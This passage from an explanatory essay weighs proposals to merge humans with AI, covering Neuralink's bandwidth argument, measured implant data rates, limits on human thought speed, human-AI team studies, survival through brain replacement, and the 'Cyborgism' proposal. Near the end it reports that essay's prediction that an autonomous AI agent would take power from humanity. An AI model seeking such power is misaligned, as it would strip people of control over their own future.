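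Musk's proposal builds on the extension view. He thinks people are already partly digital, because their phones and computers add a layer to their own thinking. But they reach this layer through their thumbs and eyes, which is far slower than the way computers exchange data with one another. He argues that as AI improves, people will lose any influence over it if they keep communicating this slowly. With a much faster link, he believes, the digital layer would work as part of them, and they would share in whatever AI could do.

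### Musk's reasons for merging

At a conference in 2016, Musk suggested adding "an AI layer" above the cortex, the outer part of the brain. The layer would work with the rest of the brain as the cortex already does with the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. According to Digital Trends, he thought this might keep people from becoming something like the pets of a superintelligence. A year later, according to Fortune (2017), he said that merging was "mostly about bandwidth", the speed of the connection, particularly for output from the brain.

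Musk also gave a political reason in an interview covered by Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said Neuralink's long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, which would bring about a "democratization of intelligence" and keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing it.

Musk supported the argument in September 2026 by saying that human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange a trillion, according to a Chinese news item, 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He said that even an AI that wanted to serve people would find talking to them like talking to a tree. He concluded that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines.

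Less than two weeks later, Musk seemed less worried about keeping up with AI. He had long warned that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks serving this role could count as success if superintelligence spreads beyond Earth, though he still worries about AI safety. Someone with that hope could be content even if merging failed.

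Musk told Axios that an early use of implants could be to carry signals past a severed section of the spine. Success in treating paralysis would be little evidence that implants can help healthy people keep up with AI. A paralysed woman gains a great deal from an implant that lets her move a cursor as well as other people do, but a healthy person would need an implant that works far better than her hands.

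### What implants do now

Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he received the first Neuralink implant. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. When he thinks about where the cursor should go, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby nerve cells, and software turns that activity into cursor movement.

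Vance exaggerates when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". The implant sends his intended movements to a computer. If he asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot runs elsewhere, and he reads its answer on a screen like everyone else.

In January 2026 Neuralink had 21 trial participants, who could control computers, phones and robotic limbs, according to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026). Seven people had received the implant at a London hospital (UCLH, *Seven GB-PRIME patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, 2026). By November the total had passed 30. That month the American drug regulator, the FDA, let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support a later application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles (Dent, *Neuralink receives FDA approval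 for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). The implant is still investigational (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

To compare implants with ordinary communication, one needs a common measure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count each character of English as about one bit, since readers can often guess the next letter. Five characters make a word. By that measure, two research implants compare with typing and speech as follows:

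| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech (2023) | Up to 62 words a minute | About 5 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for an audience | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Arbaugh's higher figures come from a different task. By mid-2024 he had reached 9.51 bits per second moving a cursor to targets, with only 15 percent of his electrodes working, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. In such tests, a correct selection earns more bits when there are more targets to choose from. Picking the right square out of 1,000 is worth about 10 bits, so one correct click a second gives about 10 bits per second. If each click chose a letter instead, the same pace would produce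 12 words a minute, or about 1 bit per second of English. He could probably hit large keys faster than tiny squares, but his score does not mean that he writes as fast as an expert typist.

In 2024 Musk predicted that data rates would rise to 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps to a million within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

### Whether thought is the bottleneck

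More electrodes will not let people communicate much faster if, as Zheng and Meister argue, people don't think much faster than they can already express their thoughts. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion.

Some of their best evidence comes from people who study a Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. His hands had hardly anything to do during that time, so slow fingers can't explain the rate. Players also tend to spend about as long looking as solving. If their fingers were the bottleneck, looking should take much less time than solving.

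Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more thoughts than one can express "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, so she feels as if she could do them all at once, but she has to do them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

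Bostrom had raised similar doubts in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain millions of bits per second, and that a large part of the brain is specialized for interpreting them. Sending more data would not help if the person took just as long to understand it. Each person's nerve cells also come to represent things in their own way, so one can't simply copy a thought from one brain to another. And a computer outside the skull is easier to upgrade and needs no surgery.

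The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table includes rates of 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called their findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought the rates for unconscious ones, such as walking, could be much higher, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a published comment in which he and a colleague argue that the unconscious control of movement carries most of the information a person handles. An implant that used those signals might give someone a very graceful robotic arm, but it would do less to help her understand what an AI system was planning, because that takes conscious thought.

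Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes the fairer objection that existing measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out that people form plans faster than they can act on them. But Jiang doubts that an implant could make much use of those extra plans. Suppose an implant picks up every reply a woman considers sending to her boss, including the rude ones. It would transmit more information, but not more of what she wants to say. She would still need time to choose a reply and confirm it.

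Implant makers still have a good reason to want more electrodes, because recording from more nerve cells helps software work out what someone is trying to say. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* argues for devices with high data rates. Yet the company's Matt Angle, though he sells implants, accepts that thought is slow. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he says this undercuts stories in which implants let people transcend their limits.

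Even if an implant greatly sped up human communication, computers would still be much faster. By Musk's figures, computers communicate ten billion times faster than people, and someone whose implant reached a million bits per second would still be a million times slower than a computer.

A faster connection to an AI system would also not give the system a reason to do what anyone wanted. Butler's coachman would be no more loyal if his employer could give him orders a thousand times faster. A fast connection could prevent some misunderstandings, because an agent that met an obstacle could ask its user before working around it. But the user would need time to think about each question, and an agent that asked often would spend most of its time waiting.

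Whether implants would democratize intelligence depends on who runs them. If most of a person's thinking took place on a company's servers, the company would have more power over her than any phone maker has today.

### Teams of people and machines

A slow human could still be worth including if she contributed something the machine lacked. For a while, this was true in chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the following year he played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters but very good at deciding which positions their programs should examine.

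In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that for about ten years after Kasparov's defeat, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but that the human now adds nothing.

Other fields show a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. Teams did worst at making decisions and better at creating things such as text and images.

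These experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of how well current teams of people and AI perform. But if the pattern holds, better AI makes it harder for a person to improve the result. On the diagnostic test that Margondai and colleagues describe, GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors who used it. The doctors could have matched GPT-4 by copying its answers, but they would have had to know when it was wrong to do better.

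Alexander argues that merging with AI will probably stop being useful before it becomes possible. He says that a calculator implanted in the head is not much better than one held in the hand, and that truly merging with AI would mean rewiring every part of the brain. By the time surgeons could do that, AI would no longer gain anything from a human partner. Some eccentric rich people might merge anyway, but they would be only slightly less far behind AI than everyone else.

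He also observes that people have never merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops, although surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. This part of his argument is weaker, because people put down a sword to free their hand, but they need a pacemaker all the time. His point about timing does not depend on this comparison. The timing point could fail if surgery improved much faster than AI, perhaps because AI had designed the implants, but then AI would already be doing the hardest part of the work without being connected to a human brain.

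The best reply is that a person can matter to a team without improving its performance. Unlike chess, which has a fixed goal, a hospital has to choose its aims, such as whether to spend its money on hip replacements or on care for premature babies. Its patients have an interest in people making that choice, even if AI draws up every plan. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but a board can set a hospital's aims by meeting once a month, without implants. Implants also wouldn't remove the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since staff with implants would still need time to think.

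### Whether anyone would survive the merger

Even if merging with machines produced beings that could keep up with AI, it would protect people alive today only if they survived the merger.

The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses a story by Greg Egan in which everyone grows up with a device called the jewel in their head. It learns to imitate the brain until the two respond identically, and then surgeons remove the brain. Schneider thinks the patient dies, because the brain and the jewel were separate things running side by side, and removing the brain does not turn it into the jewel.

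Supporters of merging can reply that surgeons should go slowly. If they replaced a few thousand nerve cells at a time with chips that did the same job, the patient would wake after each operation feeling the same, and no single operation would seem to kill her. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider warns that a series of small changes can still be fatal. Many who favour merging think a person is a pattern of memories, character and ways of thinking. But an enhancement changes that pattern, and enough enhancements could leave a different person, even if nobody could say which enhancement ended the original one.

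This can't be true of every slow change. A woman of sixty may share hardly any memories or tastes with the six-year-old she was, yet she has survived growing up. Someone who thinks merging is different has to explain why, and one explanation is that the woman has been the same living organism all along.

Eric Olson, who holds that we are organisms, examines the most complete form of merging in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists hope to move a person into a computer by copying the information in her brain. Olson doubts that transferring information could move anyone. If a carpenter in Oslo sends a table's measurements to Rome, someone there can build one like it, but the original is still in Oslo. He also asks whether having an electronic successor might be as good for a person as surviving. It might satisfy someone who mainly wants her research finished or her children looked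 after, but it would not help someone who is afraid of dying.

None of this threatens Arbaugh, who is plainly the same man he was before his implant. But the implant does not help him keep up with AI. A merger that did would have to change or replace much of the brain he thinks with, and then his survival would be in doubt. The most hopeful case is probably chips that worked exactly like his nerve cells but faster, since his memories and character could stay as they were. Even then, Olson would ask what had happened to the organism.

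### Thinking with models instead of delegating to them

*Cyborgism* (2023), an online essay, made a milder proposal that does not involve altering the brain. It urged AI safety researchers to think together with language models instead of handing tasks to agents. It predicted that an autonomous agent would eventually take power from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent this, and it proposed getting as much useful thinking done as possible before then.

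*Cyborgism* recommends using base models, which are language models trained to continue a text but not to follow instructions. They can write in almost any voice, but they drift off topic and don't pursue a goal for long. AI companies treat these traits as faults to correct. The essay argues that base models lack the focus and lasting goals that would make them dangerous agents, and proposes that a human supply these instead.

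In a program called Loom, for example, a researcher writes an opening and a language model produces several continuations, shown as the branches of a tree. She follows a promising branch, cuts off the rest, asks for more continuations, and goes back whenever a line of thought fails. Because she sets the goal and can stop at every step, the model comes close to being an extension of her in the way a calculator is.

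How much control she has is less certain. One reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person remains in control of the cyborg she becomes part of. She chooses among the branches, but the model generates them, which limits her options.

Another reader raised the problem of speed, using a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a model instantly does a share *p* of a job, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). Delegating half the work makes the job at most twice as fast, and delegating 90 percent makes it at most ten times as fast. A researcher who reads and selects every branch still does a large share of the work herself, so she can never become very fast, however good the model is.

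Janus, who had worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months, admitted in a personal account for the essay that the model was still too weak to help much directly with safety research. The main benefit was a better understanding of how such models behave.

Since then, developers have supplied many of the missing pieces themselves, and agents have taken over much of the work that the essay wanted humans to keep doing. The essay had warned that training models to act as agents would make them more dangerous and leave little time to use them well. But people delegate because an agent can work through the night without anyone choosing its next sentence, and the essay had a weaker answer to that. A laboratory that kept a researcher at every step of its safety work would now have to accept working more slowly than its rivals, or persuade them to keep researchers at every step too.
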